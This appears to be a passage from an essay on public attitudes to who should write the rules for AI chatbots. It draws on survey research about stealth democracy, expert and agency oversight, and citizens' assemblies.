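| The people and their representatives should have the final say, not unelected experts | 80% | 13% |

The correlation between the two sets of answers was -0.07, so a person's answers to one set barely predict their answers to the other. It should have been close to -1, because a person who wants less debate would presumably reject a statement in favour of more. A habit of agreeing with everything does not explain the result. Only 4 percent of respondents agreed with all eight statements, and a statistical correction for the habit moved the correlation only to -0.12.

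Neblo and colleagues conclude that the sunshine items measure how people think democracy should work, while the stealth items measure what they would settle for. On this reading, people like the present system least. As Hibbing and Theiss-Morse say, they would prefer more direct democracy to the present system, and stealth democracy to more direct democracy. But their first choice would be for representatives to consult the public before voting and explain their decisions afterwards.

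This top choice is fairly close to the later theory of Hibbing and colleagues, in which elites should decide only after they understand ordinary people's problems. The remaining dispute is whether people want to explain those problems in person.

The sunshine items sound like sentences from a civics textbook, so people may have agreed with them, as with the stealth items, because they sounded good. But respondents with higher sunshine scores were more likely to accept the real invitation, so the items do seem to measure something. Even so, people can want a say, with the final decision left to them and their representatives, without committing to an evening online.

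Neblo and colleagues also checked two of Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's interpretations. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse had inferred from their focus groups that most people reject the idea that officials need to debate because they represent different interests. When Neblo and colleagues put a close paraphrase of this idea to survey respondents, 84 percent agreed and 6 percent disagreed. In separate interviews, many people who wanted successful business people to make decisions meant that such people would be good candidates for office. These interviewees disliked the thought of oil executives writing energy policy. AI executives who write the rules for their own chatbots are in much the same position, since nobody elected them and they have a stake in the result.

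### Dissatisfied democrats in Britain

Webb called his largest group "dissatisfied democrats", a term he took from the political scientist Russell Dalton, who uses it for people who criticise politics because they believe in democracy and expect more from it. The rival view seems to describe these people. The more closely respondents fitted this type, the more willing they were to join discussions with politicians and to take part in ordinary political activities such as campaigning. They also thought more highly of referendums.

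However, many dissatisfied democrats already took part in politics. In Webb's survey, 74 percent of them had voted in the 2010 general election, compared with 65 percent of the electorate and 47 percent of stealth democrats. Three-quarters of dissatisfied democrats said they understood politics well, compared with a quarter of stealth democrats. Organisers who offer dissatisfied democrats a new way to take part may mostly hear from people who already do. The harder test of the view is whether people who don't take part now would start to, and in Webb's results people with stronger stealth attitudes were less willing to take part.

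Webb's way of measuring stealth attitudes accounts for part of that result. To the original four questions he added eight about trust in politicians, interest in politics and confidence in one's own influence. Having little interest in politics therefore raised a person's stealth democracy score, and people with little interest in politics are unsurprisingly less willing to discuss it with an MP. Neblo and colleagues used only the original four and found no overall link between stealth attitudes and hypothetical willingness to take part. The two British types also overlap, since 38 percent of Webb's respondents scored high on both measures.

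Stealth democrats were open to some forms of involvement. When Webb offered £30 for the one-day session, stealth attitudes no longer had a significant effect on willingness. *Who is willing to participate?*, the published version of his research, adds that stealth democrats look favourably on direct democracy, which gives citizens power but takes little more of their time than voting.

### When officials act on what people tell them

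None of these studies compared what people did when their input had an effect with what they did when it had none. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, come closer with records from FixMyStreet, a British website where anyone can report a pothole or a broken street light to the local council. They describe the decision to make a report with a simple formula:

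R = P × B − C

Here R is the reward from taking part, P is the probability that it has an effect, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the time and effort it takes. In a national election, P is close to zero because one vote almost never changes the result. P is much higher for reporting a pothole, and people can revise their estimate of it when they see whether the council fixes the pothole.

The researchers had data on 399,364 reports by 154,957 people between 2007 and 2013. They estimated that 18.2 percent of users whose first problem was fixed within 35 days made another report within the year, compared with 11.6 percent of other users. They counted a problem as fixed only if the council or another user had recorded the repair, to avoid counting keen users who returned to the site to record it themselves.

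That is a relative increase of 57 percent, but the study was not an experiment. Keen people may write clearer reports, which councils find easier to act on, and may also be more likely to report again anyway. Sjoberg and colleagues partly allowed for this by accounting for whether a user attached a photograph. Reporting a pothole takes only a few minutes. Early success also had a smaller effect on how many reports a user made in the long run.

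Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019), in *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, tested the same idea with a randomised experiment in Kampala, Uganda. They recruited residents to report problems with rubbish collection by text message. In randomly chosen neighbourhoods, the city used the reports to plan improvements, and residents received weekly messages saying so. In the other neighbourhoods, residents heard nothing back, and the city did not see their reports until the eight-week experiment was over.

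The city's response raised the share of people who sent at least one report by 6 percentage points. Among people recruited several months earlier, for an initial round of reporting, the share rose by 9 points, from about 18 to 27 percent. Among new recruits the estimated rise was 4 points, which could have been due to chance. Buntaine and colleagues think that people start with expectations of the government and change them only as they see what happens to their reports. The dilemma in their title is that people who expect nothing from the government do not report problems, so they never find out whether it would have responded.

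If this is right, an AI company that promises to listen may see little change in participation until people have seen it act. Showing that it has acted is also harder for the company than for the city, because a Kampala resident can see whether somebody has cleared the rubbish from her street, while a user who comments on a model specification may be one of thousands and may never know whether her comment changed it. Even a good response would not persuade everyone to take part. Nearly three-quarters of the earlier recruits who heard back from the city sent no reports.

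## The view that experts and independent bodies should decide

Some of the Kampala residents who sent no reports were probably busy, but others may have thought that rubbish should be left to the people the city employed to deal with it. A similar view of AI is that the rules should be written by people who understand the technology and have nothing to gain from what the rules say.

This view overlaps with stealth democracy, but the citizens whom Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe mainly want decision-makers who are unselfish, while people with technocratic attitudes mainly want ones who know the subject. The first group might let an unselfish person with no expertise in AI write the rules for chatbots, but that would alarm the second group.

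### Why people might delegate

Delegation saves a lot of time. If a million users each spent an hour on one draft of a model specification, they would use more than 500 working years in total, and each would have almost no chance of changing a sentence. A member of a nine-person board is paid for her time and has a real chance of deciding the outcome. It therefore makes sense for board members to read the evidence closely and for most users to leave that to them.

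The rules are also hard to judge from outside. A rule that tells a model to refuse questions about dangerous chemicals looks sensible, but it could also make the model refuse to help with a student's homework or answer a parent's question about bleach. Finding out takes a lot of testing by people who know chemistry. Some of the evidence can't be made public, because poisoners could use a list of the most dangerous answers. Even when the discussion was about ordinary politics, the most common reason uninterested Americans gave Neblo and colleagues for avoiding it was that they didn't know enough.

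The third argument is that an independent board would have fewer conflicts of interest. An AI company earns money from its models, and a politician needs votes and donations. Board members with fixed salaries and no shares in AI companies are more like the judge in Tyler's traffic court, who had nothing to gain from the verdict.

The second and third arguments are in tension, however. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them, or used to, or hope to. A board can't draw on these people's knowledge without including members who have a stake in its decisions. Independent experts are rarer in AI than in a field such as road safety.

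### What technocratic attitudes consist of

In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, a study of nine European democracies, the political scientists Eva Bertsou and Daniele Caramani divide technocratic attitudes into three parts. The first is expertise, the belief that political problems have better and worse solutions and that knowledge helps to find them. The second is elitism, the belief that decision-makers should be more capable than ordinary people. The third is anti-politics, a distrust of parties and politicians.

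People can hold one of these beliefs without the others. A populist distrusts politicians but wants power to go to ordinary people. Someone who believes in expertise may still think that ordinary people should decide after hearing from experts. The statement about "non-elected, independent experts rather than politicians or the people" combines all three beliefs, so agreement with it doesn't show which of them a respondent holds.

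This helps to explain the Finnish survey in which at least a sixth of respondents favoured both leaving decisions to experts and holding organised discussions for citizens. Those preferences can be consistent, because a person may want experts at some stages of a decision and not others. For most decisions, somebody has to notice the problem, draft the options, choose between them, carry out the choice and check the results. The nurse could want specialists to draft three possible defaults for political questions and test how a chatbot behaves under each, but still want Congress, or people like her, to pick one.

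### An agency, but not this administration

In American polls, most people favour a regulator for AI. In the September 2026 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,200 registered voters, published in HarrisX's *Our Partnerships*, 74 percent supported a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, and 66 percent prioritised it over competition with China. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans want a federal agency devoted to monitoring and regulating AI. Its surveys covered 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts.

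Only 58 percent of voters in the Harris poll said there should be more regulation of AI, so at least 16 percent wanted an agency to regulate AI but didn't call for more regulation. Some of them may want somebody to be in charge, whatever the rules are, and others may have supported the agency because it was described as "bipartisan".

Voters are much less keen on the people who currently hold power. In the same poll, 37 percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI. In a December 2025 poll of 1,800 registered voters, published by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026), 36 percent said they trusted the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and 55 percent said not a lot or not at all. Presidents normally appoint the heads of federal agencies, so an ordinary agency might inherit much of this distrust. Many voters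 apparently want government to have power over AI but don't want whoever is in office to control it, which is the usual reason for making a body independent.

### Which overseer Americans choose

Agreement weakens when pollsters ask people to choose between several bodies. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it.

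Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports which three bodies Americans most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside both government and the AI industry came first, with 48 percent. A new federal agency, similar to the one that approves medicines, had 33 percent. AI companies and an international organisation each had 21 percent, and 17 percent trusted none of the bodies listed.

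This is the clearest evidence that Americans like the idea of independent experts in charge of AI. But each person could pick three options, and more than half did not pick the experts. Experts were also the only one of these four options described as having no connection with government or industry, so part of their lead may reflect dislike of the alternatives.

RAND, an American research organisation, got a stranger result when its list of possible overseers left out independent experts. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. The survey first asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Seventy-eight percent rated this 6 out of 10 or higher, including 48 percent who gave it a 10.

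They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Respondents could choose one answer:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a partnership between government and business
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

The most common choice was "none of the above". More than half of the people who named an overseer chose one of the two partnerships.

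Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. Their statistical analysis partly supports this. Women were more likely than men to pick it over a partnership, and people with household incomes under $25,000 were more likely to do so than people with incomes above $50,000. In surveys about politics, women and poorer people also tend to say "don't know" more often.

Still, the people who chose "none of the above" seem to have placed some value on oversight. With the other factors held constant, they valued monitoring about as much as people who chose the partnership between government and business, more than those who chose private firms, and less than those who chose a multinational partnership. Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring raised their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23 percent.

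The wording may also explain this, because managing and operating an AI system means running it, whereas a regulator inspects systems that other people run. An American who wants the government to license aircraft may not want it to fly them. The list also left out a non-profit organisation, which the earlier question had mentioned as a possible overseer. Anyone who wanted a non-profit, a regulator or a panel of scientists had to choose another option or "none of the above". Some respondents surely had no opinion, but their answers can't be distinguished from those of people whose preferred option was not listed.

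### Government or companies

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gave a simpler choice to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare imaginary packages whose features vary randomly and independently, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

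Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or technological innovation. Government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents picked the proposal they preferred in each pair and also rated both.

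Across all seven countries, people slightly preferred government to companies. Making safety the goal raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, while having government develop it raised the chance by only about 3. In roughly 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same kind of author, so those pairs could not show which kind people preferred. When a government proposal was paired with a company proposal, people chose the government one about 53 percent of the time, by a rough calculation.

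The countries also differed. The table shows average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, beside the result of the experiment.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation | Preferred author of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Government, by the widest margin |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Government |
| United States | 5.40 | Government |
| Germany | 5.30 | Government |
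| Brazil | 5.28 | Technology firms, slightly |
| South Africa | 5.07 | No clear preference |
| India | 4.77 | No clear preference |

The Indian result is less certain than the others. Few Indians with little education answered, so the researchers counted some of them up to 17 times to make the sample resemble the country. Without this adjustment, Indians also preferred government.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private rule-makers where the state is less able to manage a complex technology. Their other results fit this. People who trusted their national government more had a stronger preference for government authority, while people who trusted technology companies more had a weaker one. Left-right ideology made little difference. Respondents seem to have relied more on whether a particular body could do the job than on a general belief about markets and the state.

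Preferences also varied by topic. People preferred government rules for policing and warfare but had no clear preference for the workplace, where companies are usually the ones using the AI. The experiment did not cover chatbots, so it offers little guidance on who people would want to write a model specification. The workplace result is perhaps the closest comparison, since companies also run chatbots.

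Many respondents may also not have thought about the question before, and may have been working out their views as they answered. Compared with the first group of questions they saw, their preference for government was 4 points stronger in the second group and 3 points stronger in the third. If the average was about 3 points, the preference in the first group was only about 1 point. The topics do not explain the change, because their order was random.

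### Options the surveys left out

Neither RAND nor Lundgren and Tallberg offered an option in which citizens decide. By contrast, the scale that Hibbing and Theiss-Morse criticised included "the people" but left out unselfish decision-makers.

A poll can report people's answers correctly and still miss the most popular choice if it doesn't offer that choice. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 most want a panel of citizens to write the rules, 35 want government and 25 want companies. Of the 40, 30 like government second best and 10 like companies. If a pollster offers only government and companies, government wins by 65 to 35.

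The two studies therefore can't show whether people would prefer a process run by citizens to government, companies or partnerships. Counting the "none of the above" answers as hidden support for citizens' assemblies would be a mistake. Lundgren and Tallberg's findings on government and companies are still informative, because a third option would not normally change which of those two a person prefers.

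The studies also provide limited evidence about whether people want experts to decide, because respondents may have taken "government authorities" to mean elected ministers, civil servants or an independent regulator. A German who imagined a technical agency would have given the same answer as one who imagined the chancellor. To measure the demand for expert rule, a researcher would have to offer the agency, the chancellor and the citizens' panel as separate options.

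### Lending power and giving it up

People who delegate a decision still have a say if they can take back the power to make it. A legislature that creates an agency can later change its powers, cut its budget or abolish it, and voters can replace the legislature. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Parliament gave the Bank this power by law and could pass another law to take it away.

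People who let experts decide surrender control if nobody can reverse the arrangement, or if it can be reversed only after the damage is done. The right to withdraw is of little use to people who cannot find out what the experts have been doing. The nurse needs a published rule, somewhere to complain and someone with the authority to act on complaints. Otherwise she has given up her say, even if the arrangement is legally temporary.

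How safe it is to delegate a decision also depends on whether it can be reversed. A developer can rewrite a bad default in a model specification and train the next model differently. But if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them, and no later vote can get the copies back. Delegating the second decision might therefore be risky even if the same committee could be trusted with the first.

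Taking power back can also be too easy. If politicians can dismiss the experts after any unpopular ruling, the experts have a reason to please them and lose their independence. The usual compromise deliberately slows the process by giving the experts fixed terms, allowing their removal only for misconduct, and letting the legislature change the agency's instructions by passing a law.

Harris did not tell respondents whether anyone could overrule the proposed agency, so the 74 percent probably includes both people who want to delegate power but be able to take it back and people who don't want to deal with the subject at all. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's work suggests that the first group is larger, since Americans want to know that they could step in. Researchers could check by randomly varying whether the agency can be overruled, as Lundgren and Tallberg varied who wrote the rules. If support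 fell sharply for an agency that nobody could overrule, people would be delegating in the ordinary democratic sense.

Users who leave decisions to an AI company are in a weaker position than voters who leave them to an agency, because users can switch chatbots but cannot dismiss the people who wrote the rules. An American agency might not help users much, though, given the First Amendment problems Frazier describes.

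### Whether experts on AI can decide about values

One objection is that experts on AI are not experts on values. A computer scientist can say whether a model will follow a rule, and an economist can say how rent control usually affects the supply of housing, but neither has special knowledge of whether a chatbot should volunteer its opinion on a referendum. If a board of engineers decides that, it is applying its own values and presenting the result as a technical decision.

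Supporters of delegation can reply that the public or its representatives can decide what the rules should achieve and leave experts to work out how, as Britain does with inflation. Much disagreement about AI may also be about facts. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a greater risk preferred safety to innovation more strongly, while left-right ideology did not shape the choice. If better evidence about the risks changed people's minds, it might settle part of what looks like a conflict of values.

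The separation is harder to maintain inside a single rule. Suppose a chatbot must decide whether to answer a chemistry question that is nearly always innocent. Let p be the chance that the person asking intends harm, H the expected harm from helping such a person, and B the benefit of the answer to an honest one. The chatbot should refuse if:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Experts can estimate p and predict much of what would happen in either case. Suppose they conclude that p is 1 in 500. Someone who considers the harm 1,000 times as important as the benefit should want the chatbot to refuse, because the risk is above her limit of about 1 in 1,000. Someone who considers it 100 times as important should want an answer, because his limit is about 1 in 100. They need different rules even though they accept the same facts, and further research in chemistry won't settle which ratio is right.

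A board that writes this rule has to choose a ratio, explicitly or not, and its choice may differ from the public's. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. Safety raised the first group's support for a proposal by 8.5 points less than the second group's. Few of these respondents are likely to have been AI experts, and the researchers had not planned the comparison. But governments tend to recruit expert boards from the first group, so the difference is a reason to doubt that a board would weigh safety as most people do.

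The board could also include people trained in ethics, much as Anthropic has consulted philosophers and clergy. They are good at finding inconsistencies and noticing who might be harmed. But they disagree about the hardest questions, so whoever appoints them can largely determine the answer.

A better response from defenders of expert rule is that nobody else is an expert on values either. The objection removes the experts' special claim to decide, but it doesn't show that politicians or randomly chosen citizens would choose a better ratio. The case for letting the public choose is that they have to live with the refusals and the poisonings, not that they are more skilled. Not every citizen would have to study the rule. An agency could leave the estimate of p to its scientists and publish the ratio it used, so that people who know no chemistry could object to that ratio.

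## The view that a few citizens chosen by lot should decide for the rest

Supporters of citizens' assemblies want ordinary people picked at random to make choices about values, such as how much harm a chatbot should risk to help honest users. The members would question experts and debate with one another, and the rest of the public would not need to take part.

Choosing decision-makers by lot might appeal to people who dislike politics, such as the Americans Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe. Assembly members never ran for the job, and they have no donors or re-election campaigns to worry about.

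### How an assembly works

Organisers usually go through these steps:

1. They invite a large random sample of the population, most of whom decline or don't reply.
2. They draw the members from those who volunteer, and adjust this second draw so that the group matches the population in traits such as age, gender and region.
3. The members meet, typically over a few weekends. They hear from experts, question them and talk in small groups, where a facilitator encourages quiet people to speak.
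4. They draft recommendations and vote on them.
5. Whoever set up the assembly, usually a government, decides what to do with the recommendations.

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, calls letting citizens chosen by lot decide for the rest "jury duty on steroids" in *Think You Can Do Better Than Our Politicians?*. Members receive pay, and organisers cover costs such as childcare. She recommends giving members a say in which experts they hear. She reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has recorded close to 800 groups chosen by lot to advise governments.

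Organisers also have to decide how much agreement a proposal needs. DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, wants members to look for proposals that a large majority supports. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, says that at an online assembly there in 2024, an idea went forward only if all ten people at a table could accept it. A rule like this removes drastic proposals, including any good ones that a single member can't accept.

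The second draw can balance only the traits that organisers measure. Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly had 60 members and 40 substitutes, and researchers compared its members with the country's population.

| | Members | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg citizenship only | 53% | 53% |
| Master's degree | 40% | 30% |
| Upper secondary education at most | 36% | 46% |
| Very interested in politics | 43% | 24% |
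| Satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |
| Put the environment before jobs | 77% | About half |

The assembly matched the population exactly in citizenship. But its organisers set no quota for education, and people who enjoy politics are more likely to volunteer.

Assemblies usually have tens or hundreds of members, and a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats this small size as a weakness in how well they represent the public. Size matters less than it seems to. In a purely random group of 150, the share of members who hold a given opinion will be within about 8 percentage points of the national share 95 percent of the time, whether the country is as small as Luxembourg or as large as the United States.

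Small minorities are a bigger problem. If a minority makes up a share s of the population, the chance that a random assembly of n people includes none of its members is:

(1 − s)^n

An assembly of 150 people chosen by lot has about a 22 percent chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 1 percent of the population. Organisers can reserve seats for minorities they know about. In Luxembourg, a larger assembly would not have fixed the gap in political interest between members and the public, because that gap is too wide to be chance and probably came from who volunteered.

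### The case for using assemblies on AI

One argument for choosing people by lot is that it saves time. Tang made this argument to Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI in a conversation on the website of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, saying that large random groups tend to agree on the same thing. If a second group would reach the same conclusion as the first, there is little to gain from asking it. An assembly of 150 people who meet for eight full days uses about five working years of their time, compared with more than 500 if a million users each spend an hour on a draft.

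The argument depends on whether different groups would agree. Organisers could test this by giving the same question about chatbots to two assemblies that have no contact with each other.

*Reimagining Democracy for AI* adds that a small group can have the time, information and resources to think a question through. This is especially useful for AI, because few people have settled views on what a model specification should contain. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, Frazier (2026) points out that polls only broadly indicate how the public might judge different proposals. An assembly could also help people who feel they don't know enough to take part. Landemore says that members often arrive saying they know nothing about the subject, but speak with confidence after a few sessions.

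Landemore and Tang also argue that their independent assembly could help slow the race to build the most advanced AI systems. They compare the race to a stag hunt, which succeeds only if every hunter stays in position. Each hunter would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but will chase the hare if the others seem likely to leave. AI companies and governments might similarly accept a slower pace if they trusted their rivals to keep to it. That trust requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators hired by the companies could not reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang want the assembly to be the witness.

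Citizens chosen by lot would have no lead in AI to protect, which is an advantage over companies and governments. But they would depend on technical reports written by others, and a government that distrusted those reports would have little reason to trust the citizens' conclusions.

Landemore, though, argues in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that "more people, not fewer" need a say. She would begin with an online consultation of hundreds of millions of chatbot users, because assemblies take longer to organise. Supporters of assemblies can reject the idea, which comes from the argument about saving time, that other people can leave the work to the members.

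Some of Landemore's evidence comes from assemblies she helped run. In *Policy by the People*, a 2026 review of her book on the subject, Porter finds her account of 185 French citizens discussing end-of-life care inspiring. But he would like to see an assembly that had the final say on a pressing national issue and clearly succeeded.

Porter, a political scientist, also doubts that choosing people by lot gets rid of political leaders. At the French climate assembly, a surgeon whom Landemore calls Omar shouted at an expert to stop treating the members like children. The other members liked and respected him, and he probably had more influence than most of them, although each had one seat. A quiet member might defer to him much as she would to a politician.

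### How much support assemblies have

*Support for Deliberative mini-Publics among the Losers of Representative Democracy* (Pilet, Bedock and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey of 15,406 adults in 15 Western European countries. In March and April 2020, respondents read a short description of an assembly and rated the idea of letting "randomly selected citizens make decisions instead of politicians" from 0 (a very bad idea) to 10 (a very good idea).

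The average rating was 4.32, slightly negative. About 18 percent of respondents gave the idea a 0, while 6 percent gave it a 10. Support was similar in most countries, but ranged from around 3 in Norway and Denmark to around 6 in French-speaking Belgium.

Pilet and colleagues suggest that familiarity might explain this, since French-speaking Belgium has held many assemblies and the researchers know of none in Norway or Denmark. Across all 15 countries, however, support was almost uncorrelated with the number of assemblies a country had held. Many people may never have heard of their own country's assemblies.

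The question described an assembly that takes decisions away from elected politicians, whereas most real assemblies only give advice. The researchers chose a binding assembly because they feared that people who disliked assemblies would approve of an advisory one as harmless. Earlier studies had found more support for advice than for binding decisions, and the citizen discussions that most Finns favoured were also much milder than the assembly in the question.

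An assembly on a model specification would take decisions away from company staff, whom the public never elected. People might be happier with that than with taking decisions away from politicians they had voted for, but the European survey can't show whether they would be.

### Who supports them, and why

King's College London's *Study finds Europeans are 'not ready' for citizens' assemblies* (2022) summarises another analysis of the survey, by Pilet and three colleagues, which covered 14,043 of the respondents. People's opinion of political elites made the biggest difference to how they rated assemblies. With other factors held constant, those with the best opinion of elites rated assemblies 2.72 points lower than those with the worst.

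People who felt able to understand politics were also less keen on assemblies. Those who strongly disagreed that politics was too complicated for people like them gave ratings 1.90 points lower than those who strongly agreed. More education and a more comfortable income each lowered support by 1.00 to 1.40 points.

People who find politics too complicated but would hand it to citizens like themselves may not be picturing themselves among those chosen. In earlier research, Rojon and Pilet found that disengaged citizens generally liked the idea of public deliberation but preferred to leave the seats to citizens they considered more competent. They wanted to be represented, which someone reading a poll could easily mistake for wanting to take part.

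Pilet and colleagues argue that much of the dissatisfaction behind support for assemblies comes from losing out in ordinary politics. They estimated average ratings for several groups:

| Group | Estimated rating, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Voted for a party in government | 4.0 |
| Voted for a party that is always in opposition | 4.5 |
| Living comfortably on their income | 4.0 |
| Finding it very difficult to live on their income | 4.6 |
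| Same left-right position as the government | 4.0 |
| Furthest from the government's position | 4.7 |

The pattern fits their argument, but the differences are small, and even the keenest group scored below the midpoint of 5. Non-voters were no keener than people who had voted for the government, so these results give little sign that assemblies particularly attract people who have given up on elections.

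The researchers also ran an experiment to see whether people supported assemblies because they expected to like the results. Before asking about assemblies on European integration, social benefits and immigration, they showed a random half of respondents what share of their compatriots agreed with them on each issue. Respondents who learned that most people shared their view were keener on an assembly, presumably because a random group would probably decide their way. Between the lowest and highest levels of agreement, support differed by 0.35 points on immigration and 1.38 points on social benefits. The social benefits result is harder to interpret because even respondents who had not seen the shares were keener when most people agreed with them, so they seem to have guessed correctly that they were in the majority.

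King's College London concludes that supporters see assemblies as a way to get the policies they favour, not as a benefit to the political system. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because expected results explained only part of people's support. Few political institutions would have support that didn't depend at all on expected results, since people also tend to prefer voting systems that help their own party. Still, some supporters of an AI assembly might stop supporting it the first time it makes a decision they dislike.

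### Whether people outside the room accept the result

An assembly saves the public work only if other people accept what the members decide. In earlier experiments, most of them about imaginary assemblies, people judged a decision more favourably when they heard that citizens had discussed it, but whether they liked the decision itself mattered more.

Midway through a climate assembly in Luxembourg, researchers asked 2,250 residents to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to accept recommendations from an assembly like it. The researchers randomly divided them into seven groups. Before answering, six groups each read one fact about how the assembly's members compared with the population, such as the gap in education or political interest. The seventh read only a general description of the assembly.

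People who read only the description answered 6.2 on average. Those who learned that the assembly matched the population in citizenship averaged 6.3. None of the six facts made a statistically significant difference, so most people seem not to have cared much who the members were.

The facts may have mattered more to people whose expectations they contradicted. Respondents had said a few months earlier whether they would accept an assembly's recommendations. Among those who had been unwilling or unsure, learning that the assembly matched the population in citizenship raised acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4. Among those who had been willing, acceptance fell when they learned that the assembly had too few less-educated people, or too many supporters of the government or of climate action. These results are tentative, because this split alone involved twelve comparisons and none would remain significant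 after a strict correction for that number.

The largest effect was among highly educated respondents who learned that less-educated people were underrepresented. Their acceptance was 0.94 points lower than that of similar people who read only the description. The researchers had expected people to care most about whether their own group had enough seats. These respondents may have felt that a group with little power elsewhere should at least get its share of seats in an assembly.

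Residents answered before the assembly had published any recommendations, and it is easy to agree to accept an unknown proposal. A commuter who gave a 7 might change her mind if the members recommended a higher tax on petrol.

In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended loosening the restrictions on abortion, the government put the issue to a referendum, and voters effectively legalised abortion. The result suggests that an assembly's advice can win a national vote on a divisive subject. But voters made the final decision, so nobody had to accept the assembly's judgement in place of their own.

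In France, the assembly's own members were among those who struggled to accept the outcome. They had written 149 climate proposals, and Porter reports that by the end they were extremely dissatisfied, believing that politicians had taken control away from them. Making an assembly advisory to reassure the public therefore risks disappointing its members.

### How many people would get a seat

Suppose a country with 200 million adults held ten national assemblies a year, each with 150 members, and never chose anyone twice. In 50 years it would seat:

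10 × 150 × 50 = 75,000 people

That is 0.0375 percent of the adults, or about one in 2,700, if the population stays fixed. The real share would be lower because millions of young people would become adults during those 50 years. Giving every adult in the fixed population one seat would take nearly 27,000 assemblies a year, on AI or any other subject.

The Conference on the Future of Europe, held in 2021 and 2022, combined assemblies with open events. Its four European panels each had 200 randomly selected citizens. Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota report in Fortune (2023) that 700,000 people took part in events and 5 million visited the website. Only 800 seats at the European level were filled by lot, so almost everyone who took part did so in some other way.

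The odds of being chosen are much better in small places. If a town with 20,000 adults held one assembly of 50 people every year, it would seat 2,500 in 50 years, or one in eight. A town could therefore use assemblies to involve a fair share of its residents in decisions about data centres or school software, but a national assembly on a chatbot's rules can't involve a fair share of the country.

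National assemblies let people be represented by others like them, but give them hardly any chance to take part themselves. The nurse could expect some members to work shifts, and perhaps one or two to work in a hospital. They would probably notice problems that a board of engineers would miss. But she would almost certainly never serve, and she couldn't vote for the members or remove them. An equal chance of being chosen is fair, but it gives her no influence over the decision unless she is picked. An assembly may still be enough for her if she mainly wants a sensible rule.

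### Whether the rest would be deferring blindly

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher, objects that giving assemblies the power to decide requires everyone else to defer blindly to the members. Citizens also have to obey laws made by politicians, but they can vote those politicians out. Assembly members leave when their work is finished, and nobody can punish them for a bad decision.

Supporters say that people can trust an assembly's members because they are similar to everyone else, but an assembly is supposed to change its members. Landemore describes a climate sceptic called Jules, who carried his luggage around during the first weekend of the French climate assembly because he expected to leave at any minute. He stayed to the end and later ran for office in his home region. A sceptic at home might have felt well represented by Jules on the first morning, but by the last weekend he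 had heard months of evidence and argument that she had not heard.

Suppose 60 percent of the public want chatbots to answer a certain kind of medical question, and an assembly starts with the same split. After hearing from doctors, only 35 percent of the members still want this. The members' initial similarity to the public gives the majority outside no reason to accept the assembly's new view. To have a reason, people need to know what changed the members' minds and whether it would have changed their own.

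Defenders reply that an assembly can serve as a trusted source. People often rely on others' judgement, for example when they buy the washing machine a consumer magazine recommends. They don't repeat the tests, but they know the magazine doesn't sell washing machines, and they can read how it tested them. An assembly could similarly publish who its members were, which experts they heard, how they voted and why the minority disagreed. The nurse could read a page of this on her break and decide whether to follow the majority.

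This is a good reply if people do check. Midway through the Luxembourg assembly, about 70 percent of survey respondents said they had heard of it, but on average they answered only one of three factual questions about it correctly. Many of them would have been trusting a body they knew almost nothing about. Journalists, campaigners and political parties can do some of the checking for them, as they do with parliaments.

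The reply also works better for advice than for binding decisions. Irish voters could reject the assembly's recommendation on abortion if they found its reasons weak. If an assembly had the final say on how chatbots answer medical questions, the nurse would get the same answers whether or not she trusted its members.

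## Whether calls for a public say in AI are wishes to take part

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered American voters. Voters of both parties wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley's billionaires, to decide how AI develops. But AI came last when the same voters said which of 13 issues they cared about.

These results are compatible, because people can care who makes a decision without caring much about its subject. They also don't show what voters meant. Some may have wanted to take part themselves, while others may only have wanted to stop the billionaires.

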